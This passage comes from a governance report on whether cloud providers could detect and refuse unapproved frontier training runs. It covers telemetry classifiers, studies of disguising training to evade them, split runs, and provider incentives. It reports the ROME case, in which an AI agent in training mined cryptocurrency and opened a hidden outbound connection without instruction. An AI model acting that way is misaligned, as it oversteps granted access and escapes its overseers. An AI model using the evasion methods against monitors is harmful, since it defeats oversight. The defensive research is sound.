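The record is the same as for the administrator, and it names whoever made the change, not the executive who ordered it. A lab could make a secret run harder to hide by automatically alerting a director or an outside auditor whenever someone changes an SCP. But the alert would arrive after the rule was lifted, and the executive could say the change was for an approved run. That explanation would sound ordinary if the lab lifts the ban for every approved run.

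An organization policy is an internal rule for a lab's chief executive, even though the provider's software enforces it. AWS customers can detach any service control policy (SCP) without asking AWS, except for a few that AWS manages, and Google Cloud customers can delete their own policies. The policy would be an outside limit on the executive only if someone outside the lab controlled the AWS management account or the equivalent Google Cloud roles.

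## What a cloud provider can see of a training run

A chief executive can get around a lab's own policies, and a quota applies equally to chips that train a model and chips that serve users. A provider acting as second approver would therefore have to recognize a large training run for itself. It knows some useful things before the run begins, but can learn others only by measuring the machines during the run.

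### Before the run

The provider knows how many chips the lab has ordered, what type they are and how long the lab will rent them. It also knows the network layout, including whether the links between chips are fast enough for a large run. Heim and colleagues treat this information as the simplest basis for workload classification, or working out what kind of job a customer is running. In 2024, a customer who wanted tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network was much more likely than others to be planning a large training run. The length of the rental then shows whether a run above the threshold is possible.

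Using chip orders to detect large training runs works well for new customers. But a frontier lab always has enough chips for a large run, so its orders show only that it could do one, not whether it is doing one.

The provider may also have asked what the machines are for. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask every customer with a large enough cluster to declare what it is for, check the declaration with automated classification, and investigate when the result is unclear. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), US providers had no binding duty even to verify who their customers were in June 2026. CNAS described the providers' knowledge of their customers as "informal awareness". The export rule of November 2026 added checks, but only for certain foreign customers.

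### How training differs from serving users

In each step of a training run, the chips pass data through the model (the forward pass). They then calculate how to change each parameter to improve the result (the backward pass) and update the model. Normally all the chips finish one step before any of them starts the next. A chip serving users does only forward passes, and requests reach it at irregular times.

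This gives training a rhythm. The chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, explain. Along with the signs that Heim and colleagues expected of frontier training in 2024, it suggests the following differences:

| What the provider can measure | Large pretraining run | Serving users |
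|---|---|---|
| Chip use | High and fairly constant for weeks | Rises and falls with demand |
| Power | Regular swings across the whole cluster | Irregular swings |
| Traffic between machines | Heavy, in regular patterns | Mostly within small groups of machines |
| Traffic to the internet | Little | A steady flow of requests and answers |
| Billing | Chips and hours | Chips and hours |

Data center engineers already have to plan for training's power swings. When much of a training cluster pauses, a site's power use can fall from nearly full to 20–25% within seconds and recover just as fast, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of how many extra servers could safely share a power supply in cloud data centers. The study found headroom of only about 3% for training, because the servers' power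 peaks coincided, compared with about 21% for serving users.

Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize. The model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which requires only forward passes, and the chips update its parameters in short bursts. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Alibaba, cites earlier findings that the attempts often take up roughly 70% of the process. The team's software can also switch chips between attempts and updates. A provider that looked only for backward passes could mistake most of this work for serving users and badly underestimate the size of the run. The lack of internet traffic might still reveal the training, unless the tasks involve going online.

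### Estimating the total computation

Heim and colleagues call measuring a job's size "compute accounting." One of the two methods they describe, the theoretical method, applies the hardware-based formula to billing records, with an assumed utilization. For example, 10,000 H100s rented for 30 days could do at most $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations of 16-bit training, or about $10^{25}$ at 40% utilization.

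The empirical method replaces the assumption with measurements. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they carry out, and the provider can also measure memory traffic, network traffic and power. Power is the roughest guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

Both methods give an upper limit for any one training run, since the customer may have divided the chips among several jobs. The provider has to classify the workloads to divide up the total. If 60% of the chip-hours in the example went to serving users, the lab used about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations for everything else, including training.

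The forum post *flop around and find out llm training workload size* points out that the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now depend entirely on developers' own reports. Even a rough figure from the cloud provider would therefore help.

### What seemed feasible in 2024

Heim and colleagues based their assessment on providers' privacy policies and on interviews with six commercial providers. They sorted the available data by how much it reveals:

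| Data | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records, such as chips and hours | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster readings, such as power and traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Readings from each machine, such as chip use and memory traffic | Some did | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
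| Code, training data and settings | No | Providers normally could not inspect it |

They judged that providers could measure how much compute a customer uses, and could probably also recognize large-scale pretraining and large-scale serving. Providers could not check anything more specific, such as which data a lab trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code or data, which they considered unacceptable.

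The evidence on classification was thin. In one earlier study, researchers used readings from more than 3,000 jobs to tell AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy, across ten kinds of model. But researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few hardware setups, and real customers are more varied. Heim and colleagues also warned that a 5% error rate might be far too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They left open how well classification would work against a customer trying to hide.

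### Experiments with hidden training

Three studies from 2026 test this, each with measurements from a different place. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used once-per-second readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, serving and non-AI jobs on nine kinds of chip. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

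The classifier wrongly labeled about 3% of non-training readings as training. At that rate, 10,000 chips that were only serving users would produce about 300 false alarms every half minute. A provider would have to combine readings from many chips over a longer period before acting on them.

Rahman and Tajdari then tried to evade their own classifier over five rounds, using 20 families of disguise. They slowed the chips down, imitated cryptocurrency mining and mixed small amounts of training into a stream of ordinary requests. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, they left one family at a time out of its training data and then tested it on that family. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of training disguised across several chips.

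The classifier did much worse when the evader had studied an earlier version of it. In one such attack, the evader ran a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy rated training as unlikely. The classifier's detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% when attacks of this kind were unfamiliar, but it caught them all once it had examples to learn from.

Rahman and Tajdari expect the defender to keep an advantage because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An evader has to use that extra energy to train, even if they spread it over a longer time. This should hold for larger clusters, but their biggest machines had eight chips, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

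The readings also have to be genuine, but anyone who controls the software that collects them on the machine can invent them or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

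Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise against a classifier trained on the other three. These classifiers caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth disguise mixed ordinary requests with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. Its detection rate ranged from 48% to 88%, and rose to at least 98% when they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each update. LoRA fine-tunes an existing model, so it would be of little use to an insider who wanted to pretrain a new one.

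A regulator would need permission to install such probes and probably staff on site, but a cloud provider owns the building and the cables. The provider could also manage without a probe on every machine. Kimpson and colleagues studied the use of a single power meter for a whole data center. Their method cuts the power record into 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each rhythm in each piece, and looks for a strong rhythm that persists and drifts only slowly. The rhythm drifts because overheating chips and congested networks change the length of a training step, and simpler tests that look for a fixed rhythm fail to follow it.

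When the operator did not try to hide, the method caught at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. The meter had to take at least two readings a second. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method, hiding up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model with this disguise.

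These results come from simulated data centers. Kimpson and colleagues did not model a battery large enough to smooth out the power and hide the rhythm completely. The method also detects regular cycles of any kind, so other equipment with a similar rhythm can cause false positives.

Other jobs on the same power meter may hide a lab insider's training run better than any disguise. In the main simulations, one training run used 90% of the power for AI work, and the disguises included cutting its share to as little as 20%. An insider who took 32,500 of a lab's 700,000 chips would use less than 5% of that power. The lab's approved training runs would also produce rhythms in power use, so a site-wide meter could show signs of training every day without revealing an extra run. Separate meters for each building or row of machines would help.

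### Runs split across accounts or providers

A lab could also divide a large run into pieces that each look small. It could train for a while in one account, save the model and continue in another, or train in several places at once and combine the results from time to time. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way for providers to detect both methods.

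The provider first compares each job with three thresholds: total computation, computation per second and the speed of the links between machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as possible training. For a legal limit of $10^{26}$ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the first threshold at $10^{24}$, low enough to catch the pieces of a larger run.

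The provider next adds up the customer's suspicious jobs that follow one another, and those that run simultaneously and exchange a lot of data. It inspects the customer if the combined computation passes the legal limit, or if the jobs run fast enough to train a frontier model in less than three or four years. Splitting a run into consecutive jobs therefore doesn't help the customer avoid inspection, because the jobs add up to the same total and run at the same speed.

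Seferis and Fist argue from the properties of training and do not test the procedure on real jobs. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that these providers know who their customers are, and that they share reports on large jobs with one another or with a central body. Heim and colleagues thought a single provider could fairly easily link jobs across its own data centers but would struggle when other providers ran some of them. If providers do not share reports, an executive who rents from two providers, or through a shell company, could avoid the check.

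Seferis and Fist also identify a technical weakness in detection, because training could be done with almost no communication between sites. Researchers have cut this traffic about 500-fold, but only for small models of up to a billion parameters, on four servers with eight chips each. Seferis and Fist think the remaining traffic for a frontier model would be large and regular enough to notice. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) are more worried, and warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that these methods could make training harder to detect and to shut down.

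The procedure is better at finding an unknown developer than at monitoring a frontier lab. A customer needs only about 2,700 H100s at 40% utilization to complete $10^{26}$ operations in three years. A frontier lab would exceed the thresholds all the time, so the provider would learn little from the alerts.

### Encryption, dedicated clusters and the lab's own software

How much of a training run a provider can measure depends on what it rents out. If the provider runs the basic software on each machine, it can read the chip's counters without asking the lab. Rahman and Tajdari assume this when they treat a cloud customer as the evader. But if a lab rents whole machines in a dedicated cluster and installs its own operating system, the lab's administrators control the software that reports the counters. The provider could then rely only on equipment it still runs, such as power meters and perhaps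 network switches.

The lab's job scheduler records each job's name and who started it, but the provider does not have these records unless the lab shares them.

Encryption hides the content of network traffic, but not how much of it there is, when it flows or which machines it connects. A provider can therefore recognize the communication patterns of training, though it cannot read the code or data to find out what the model is learning.

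Confidential computing might change what a cloud provider can see of a training run. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, can run a job in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot look into. They can also produce a signed statement about the job, such as confirmation that a certain program ran. In principle, a lab could prove that it trained on an approved dataset without showing the data to the provider.

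Heim and colleagues considered these methods promising but unproven in practice, and noted that researchers had done less work on checking training than on checking finished models. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building such checks into chips and servers would take two to four years. The customer also chooses what to reveal and to whom, so an executive could decline to provide a statement unless the provider made one a condition of using the machines.

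### The ROME case

*Let It Flow* describes an incident at Alibaba while a team was using reinforcement learning to train ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs code. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Someone or something was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred irregularly over several training runs. The team compared the times of the firewall's alerts with its own records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. Without being instructed to, the agent had used some of the chips for cryptocurrency mining and had opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address.

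The firewall detected suspicious traffic, but the team needed its own training logs to trace it to ROME. The report does not specify how much computing power the agent diverted. It is weak evidence of what an independent provider could see, because Alibaba owns both the cloud company and the lab.

The case shows that a provider's ordinary security tools can catch misuse of training machines that the lab has missed. A secret training run would be harder to catch this way, because mining software has to contact other computers on the internet, whereas pretraining can go on for weeks with little outside traffic. The alert also went to the team doing the training, which might have been told to ignore it if an executive had ordered the activity.

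### Whether anyone approved the run

Even if a provider could measure every training run perfectly, it could not tell from those measurements whether a lab's board had approved the run. Suppose the board approves a run of $10^{26}$ operations in March, and the provider watches it start. In May, the provider detects another run of the same size. The board may have approved this one too, the lab may have restarted the first run after a fault, or the run may be the chief executive's secret project. The chips, power and network traffic would look the same in all three cases.

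To tell an approved training run from an unapproved one, the provider needs a record of whose consent the lab requires and what those people have approved, including the size of the run, the machines and the dates. The lab has to supply this record in advance, because the provider can't get it by measuring the machines.

With that record, the provider could challenge the run in May. But it would not detect an executive who got approval for an ordinary run and then changed the training data to give the model a secret loyalty, because the run's size, machines and dates would all match the approval.

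## Whether a cloud provider would refuse a large customer

A cloud provider with a record of the board's approvals could recognize a training run the board had not approved. Someone at the provider would then have to refuse the order or stop the job. The lab might account for a large share of the provider's future revenue, and the person demanding the machines might be the executive who signed the contract.

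### How much providers depend on two labs

OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of $1.57 trillion in signed AI computing contracts, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). The total is based on each contract's face value, so it includes some money the labs may never spend.

Oracle looks the most exposed of the big providers. It has about $300 billion in the count, all from OpenAI. At the end of November 2025, Oracle reported $523 billion in remaining performance obligations (contracted revenue it has yet to earn), and OpenAI's contract made up more than half of that.

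Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI made up about 45% of its $625 billion in commercial obligations. By the end of September, the total had grown to $677 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). OpenAI's $250 billion commitment from October 2025 would be 37% of the new total if OpenAI had used none of it yet.

Amazon and Google depend less on any one lab. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Spread evenly over ten years, Amazon's minimum is $11 billion a year, or about 9% of AWS's 2025 revenue. Google's works out at about $16.5 billion a year, or 28% of Google Cloud's 2025 revenue. Amazon also has about $138 billion in contracts with OpenAI.

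Smaller providers can depend almost entirely on a lab. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the labs' largest commitments with their suppliers' revenue and found that the commitment to Nscale, a young company, was 3,133 times Nscale's revenue for a year. On October 8, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, not the $70 billion that investors had been discussing. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%. Other technology shares also fell, so the report may not have been the cause. Still, executives at those companies would think carefully before starting a dispute with OpenAI.

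Research, including training, is also a large part of what the labs buy. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, compared with $2.4 billion in costs for serving its customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). A provider known for blocking training could lose the larger part of this business.

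The labs also need the providers. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who bought through cloud companies' marketplaces. An Anthropic executive who punished Amazon for a refusal would put some of those sales at risk.

### The direct cost of a refusal

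A provider that refused a run of $10^{26}$ operations could lose relatively little revenue. The run would use 70 million H100 chip-hours, which would rent for $175 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. That is 1.6% of the $11 billion that Anthropic must pay Amazon in an average year.

Amazon might not lose even that, because Anthropic owes its minimum payments to Amazon and Google regardless of how much it uses the machines. If Amazon stopped one job on a cluster Anthropic was already renting, Anthropic would owe the same amount as before.

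How a provider refuses a run affects when it gets paid. Sean points out that Anthropic pays only as its suppliers hand over capacity. A provider that held back new machines would therefore delay its own income, but stopping a job on existing machines would not. This gives the provider a reason to prefer stopping jobs, although the quota system and the sales process are designed for holding back machines.

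The larger risk for the provider is losing the contract. According to AIStockWire, Anthropic can end its minimum-spend agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a material breach and fails to fix it. If Amazon refused a training run without a contractual right to do so, Anthropic's chief executive could call this a breach and threaten to cancel the rest of the $110 billion. A provider's lawyers would probably advise it to supply the machines unless the contract clearly allowed a refusal.

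### Providers as shareholders

The providers also own parts of the labs. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company, worth about $161 billion at the offering price, and Google held 13.4%, worth about $147 billion. *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?* (Bishop, 2026) argues that Amazon's biggest payoff from Anthropic is its stake. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

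*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the contracts Anthropic filed with its prospectus let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A provider that ties funding to a lab's growth usually wants the lab to train better models as soon as possible.

But a shareholder would also lose if a chief executive took a lab's best model for private use. This gives Amazon a reason to stop a secret run that a cloud provider with no stake in the lab would not have. However, a public refusal might hurt the share price. If Anthropic's shares fell by 10% on the news, Amazon's stake would lose about $16 billion, roughly 90 times the rent in the example above. Amazon might therefore prefer to raise its doubts privately with the chief executive, even though this would warn the person behind the secret run.

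Amazon and Google can't use their shares in Anthropic to intervene, because their class of stock has no vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organized by its seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the directors. So a provider's power to stop a training run would have to come from its cloud contract.

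In January 2025, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of the deals between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The FTC had used its legal powers to demand documents from the companies. Its staff found that the providers had received equity and rights to some of the labs' revenue. They had also received, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted, to control some decisions and to be the exclusive supplier of certain services. In return for the investment, the labs had promised to spend much of it on the investor's cloud.

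These findings help the case for a second approver in one respect, because labs have already given providers contractual rights over some of their decisions. A narrow right to refuse training runs would therefore not be completely new. But labs gave up the existing rights in exchange for money and machines, and those rights protect the provider's investment. The FTC's staff also warned that the deals could make it harder for a lab to change providers, and could give providers sensitive technical and business information that other companies do not get. If a lab cannot easily leave, its provider can refuse a request with less risk of losing the customer, but can also abuse its position more easily.

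### Providers as rivals

A provider may refuse too readily if it competes with the lab. Google sells Gemini to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers, and Amazon has its Nova models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud partners may prioritize their own computing needs or those of "competitors in which they have invested", and may use what they learn about Anthropic in their own products. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry when she chaired the agency, told Axios that cloud providers' stakes in AI labs create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators.

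In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf was buying access to a model, not renting chips, but the incident shows how quickly an AI company may withdraw a service that could benefit a competitor.

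A provider that rents computing power to a lab and owns shares in it has reasons to approve a run it should refuse, but it also competes with the lab, which gives it reasons to refuse runs it should approve. These biases affect different requests, so they don't cancel out. The provider might obstruct the lab's next flagship model, which everyone knows about, yet give an important chief executive the benefit of the doubt about a run that nobody else has heard of.

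### SpaceX's terms with Anthropic

SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began renting computing power to Anthropic in May 2026. According to SpaceX's prospectus, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the same terms.

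Musk then wrote on X that the deal was much shorter, a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term, Gizmodo reported. He promised Anthropic a reasonable way out but said SpaceX might need the machines back if computing power became very scarce, according to Parameter. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* notes that the short term would let SpaceX take the chips back to train Grok, xAI's competitor to Claude.

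The companies have since changed the terms, and there are now two agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic, Amended*. Either side can give 90 days' notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March 2027 on the other. In June, SpaceX's prospectus implied that the first notice could come as early as about August 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic and SpaceX*.

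A right to end the agreement on 90 days' notice is a poor way to stop a training run. If SpaceX gave notice on the day Anthropic began a run of $10^{26}$ operations, Anthropic could still finish it within the 90 days using 32,500 H100s.

Musk claimed a stronger right in another post, writing that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that this condition was not in the companies' press release and that it was unclear whether it was in the contract. Willison pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm.

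If this right exists, it is the closest thing to a provider's safety veto over a frontier lab. But it would be a poor check on insiders. It depends on what the AI does, so it might not apply until the model was finished and in use. It would give the decision to the head of a competing lab, and Musk described no procedure for using the right or appealing its use. Anthropic's board would have no say in whether SpaceX used it.

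SpaceX would also give up a great deal of money by withdrawing. An unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg has reported is Anthropic, provided $5.0 billion, or 34.5%, of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX still insisted on being able to withdraw, apparently because its leaders thought they might one day value the chips more than the rent. This makes the company more willing to refuse a large customer, but not more neutral.

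### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI have already tried a form of joint approval. In October 2023, OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board that approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability level, such as GPT-4. The board could withhold approval for a release but had no role in deciding whether to train a model. Its authority came from an agreement between the companies, and no public account describes a technical lock that kept a model offline until the board approved it.

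In a June 2024 New York Times article by Kevin Roose, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said that the board later learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, but did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

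A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. The company then corrected this and confirmed that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4. It also confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although it approved them later.

OpenAI's directors learned of the missing approval by accident. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that an OpenAI employee stopped one of them in a hallway and mentioned it after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had brought it up.

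Hagey also describes two occasions on which Sam Altman gave colleagues wrong information about the safety board. Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. Later, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal department considered a review of GPT-4 Turbo unnecessary. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied having said so.

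The India test is the best precedent available, though it is only one case and was by all accounts a limited trial. In that test, the cloud provider, Microsoft, skipped the check. Microsoft had a commercial reason to hurry because it wanted to challenge Google in search, and it already had a copy of the model that it could run on its own machines. If the model had needed a code from the safety board to start, Microsoft's staff would at least have noticed that they did not have one.

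The episodes involving Altman are a good reason for a provider to confirm approvals directly with the directors. Toner discovered the mistake only because she asked for proof.

It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still exists. The main terms that Microsoft and OpenAI published for their new agreement in October 2025 do not mention it. They do create an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI that it has achieved AGI. The panel's decision affects the companies' commercial rights, but the panel has no stated power over training.

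### Customers that providers have cut off

Cloud providers do sometimes refuse customers. Three well-known cases involved customers that were much smaller than a frontier lab:

| Customer | What prompted the cutoff | Speed | Importance to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, a social network (AWS, January 2021) | Posts encouraging violence, after the attack on the US Capitol | About a day after AWS gave notice | Tiny next to AWS's revenue of $45 billion in 2020 |
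| NSO Group, a spyware company (AWS, July 2021) | An investigation by Amnesty International | About a day after publication | Very small |
| Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit (Microsoft, September 2025) | An investigation by The Guardian and two partner outlets | Seven weeks after publication | One part of a government customer |

AWS told Parler on January 9 that it would suspend the site late the next day. Over the previous weeks, AWS had sent the company 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, arguing among other things that the contract entitled it to 30 days' notice. AWS replied that the contract allowed an immediate suspension when a customer broke the rules, and a judge declined to order AWS to restore the service. Parler was offline for about a month, until it found another host.

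AWS's suspension of Parler shows how quickly a hyperscaler can act when its contract allows it. Acting within a day would be fast enough to stop almost any large training run. But AWS had little money at stake and was under intense public pressure. Keeping Parler would probably have hurt its reputation more than the suspension hurt its revenue.

Microsoft's case is closer to a secret training run because the company could not easily see what its customer was doing. In August 2025, The Guardian reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 had used Azure to store recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft had investigated the military's use of its products earlier that year and said it found no evidence of misuse. After the report, it hired an outside law firm and searched its own business records, without reading the customer's data. In September, it disabled some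 of the unit's cloud storage and AI services but continued its other work for the Israeli government.

Microsoft learned what was happening from outsiders, and then took seven weeks to act. In that time, a lab could finish a run of $10^{26}$ operations on about 60,000 H100s. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer it to AWS.

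In each case, the provider acted after the accusation became public. No victims would post about a secret training run, and no newspaper would ask for comment. The provider's staff would have to refuse the run because an approval was missing, when nobody outside would blame them for allowing it.

### Auditors paid by the plants they checked

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested whether auditors report honestly on the companies that pay them. The state required many polluting industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's regulator to try a different system.

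The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new rules for two years. They chose these plants' auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check their accuracy. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate reports. The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

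Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for one kind of air pollution. According to independent measurements, the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the payment and supervision changed their behavior, and not just that the researchers had found more honest auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

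The experiment is strong evidence that a checker's independence depends on who hires and pays it. A cloud provider is in some ways worse placed to stay independent than the auditors in Gujarat, because it could lose a contract worth tens of billions of dollars, whereas an auditor who lost a client lost one fee.

The comparison is inexact because a plant could easily replace an honest auditor with a more cooperative one, while a lab cannot replace a gigawatt of data centers in a week. The auditors were also selling the report itself, so a plant that wanted a false report had a reason to shop around. Labs choose a provider mainly for its machines, and a lab's board would want the check to be honest.

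The researchers changed several things at once, so the results do not show how much each change contributed to the improvement. Some would be easier to copy than others. Nobody could assign labs to cloud providers at random or pay all their computing bills from a central fund. But a lab could pay its provider a fixed fee for reviewing requests, whether or not they are approved, and an outsider could recheck a sample of the decisions. The provider would then no longer be paid directly for approving requests, but it would still want to keep the lab as a customer.

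### Refusing an insider on the lab's behalf

In most of these examples, enforcing a rule meant going against the customer's wishes. Parler wanted to stay online, and the plant owners in Gujarat wanted their plants to look clean. Defenders of provider approval can reply that a provider enforcing a rule set by the lab's own board is giving its customer what it paid for. The provider would lose little or no rent, and it might save the lab from a disaster.

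The argument that a cloud provider would refuse is a good one when the insider is an engineer. The provider can call the lab's security team, which will welcome the warning, and a sales manager would not risk a contract worth billions to help an engineer steal computing time.

A cloud provider's limit is weaker when the insider is the lab's chief executive, because the provider's senior staff may have dealt with that person for years and rarely spoken to another director. The executive may also decide which provider gets the next contract. If the executive and the board disagree, the provider has to guess who will end up in charge.

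Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud provider and largest investor, faced a version of this choice when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. It in effect backed Altman against the board. Within three days, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Greg Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. OpenAI employees who threatened to quit wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all of them.

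Microsoft had defensible reasons for backing Altman, since the board had barely explained its decision and Microsoft stood to lose billions if OpenAI fell apart. Nobody was accusing Altman of a secret training run, and a provider might behave differently if a director showed it evidence of one. But the episode makes it hard to assume that a provider will side with a lab's board just because the board is legally right.

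The provider's staff are also more likely to notice the harm from wrongly refusing a run than from wrongly approving one. Suppose that over several years 200 runs reach the provider without proof of approval, of which 199 are honest runs with late paperwork and one is secret. Each time the staff refuse an honest run, an important customer complains and expensive chips sit idle. If they approve the secret run, they may never find out. Staff who judge each case by experience will therefore learn to approve runs without proof.

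The provider is more likely to refuse if its staff have no discretion. If the contract forbids them to supply machines without the consent of the lab's board, an account manager can tell the lab's chief executive that the provider is not allowed to decide. An executive can still appeal to the provider's leadership, but would have to ask them to breach the contract and explain why they could not simply ask the board.

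## How much lab computing an outside provider controls

A cloud provider's refusal matters less if a lab's chief executive can move the training run elsewhere, and in late 2026 that is easier at some labs than at others. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their computing power from outside companies, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mostly train in data centers that their own companies run.

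### Anthropic's contracts

Companies usually measure a data center by the power it can draw, and one gigawatt can run about 700,000 H100s. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* counted agreements for at least 14.8 gigawatts, worth up to $517 billion, as of September 2026. The total is the reporters' sum of announced deals, not a figure from Anthropic. Anthropic already had one to two gigawatts before these deals, according to Parekh.

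Amazon and Google account for 11 of the 14.8 gigawatts. Parekh also lists Microsoft (about one gigawatt), SpaceX, two specialist cloud companies (Lambda and Nscale), and TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner that is leasing Anthropic a 401-megawatt site in Kentucky. In August, Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta, a newly launched startup, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*.

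Anthropic's prospectus gives a larger total because it counts purchases and leases of every kind. The total in the November 10 version was $900.9 billion, about half of it due after 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors note that $213.8 billion of the previous version's $895.4 billion total was in deals that could still be terminated or that depended on conditions, such as the supplier finding financing. The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft made up only 31% of the total, by Sean's calculation.

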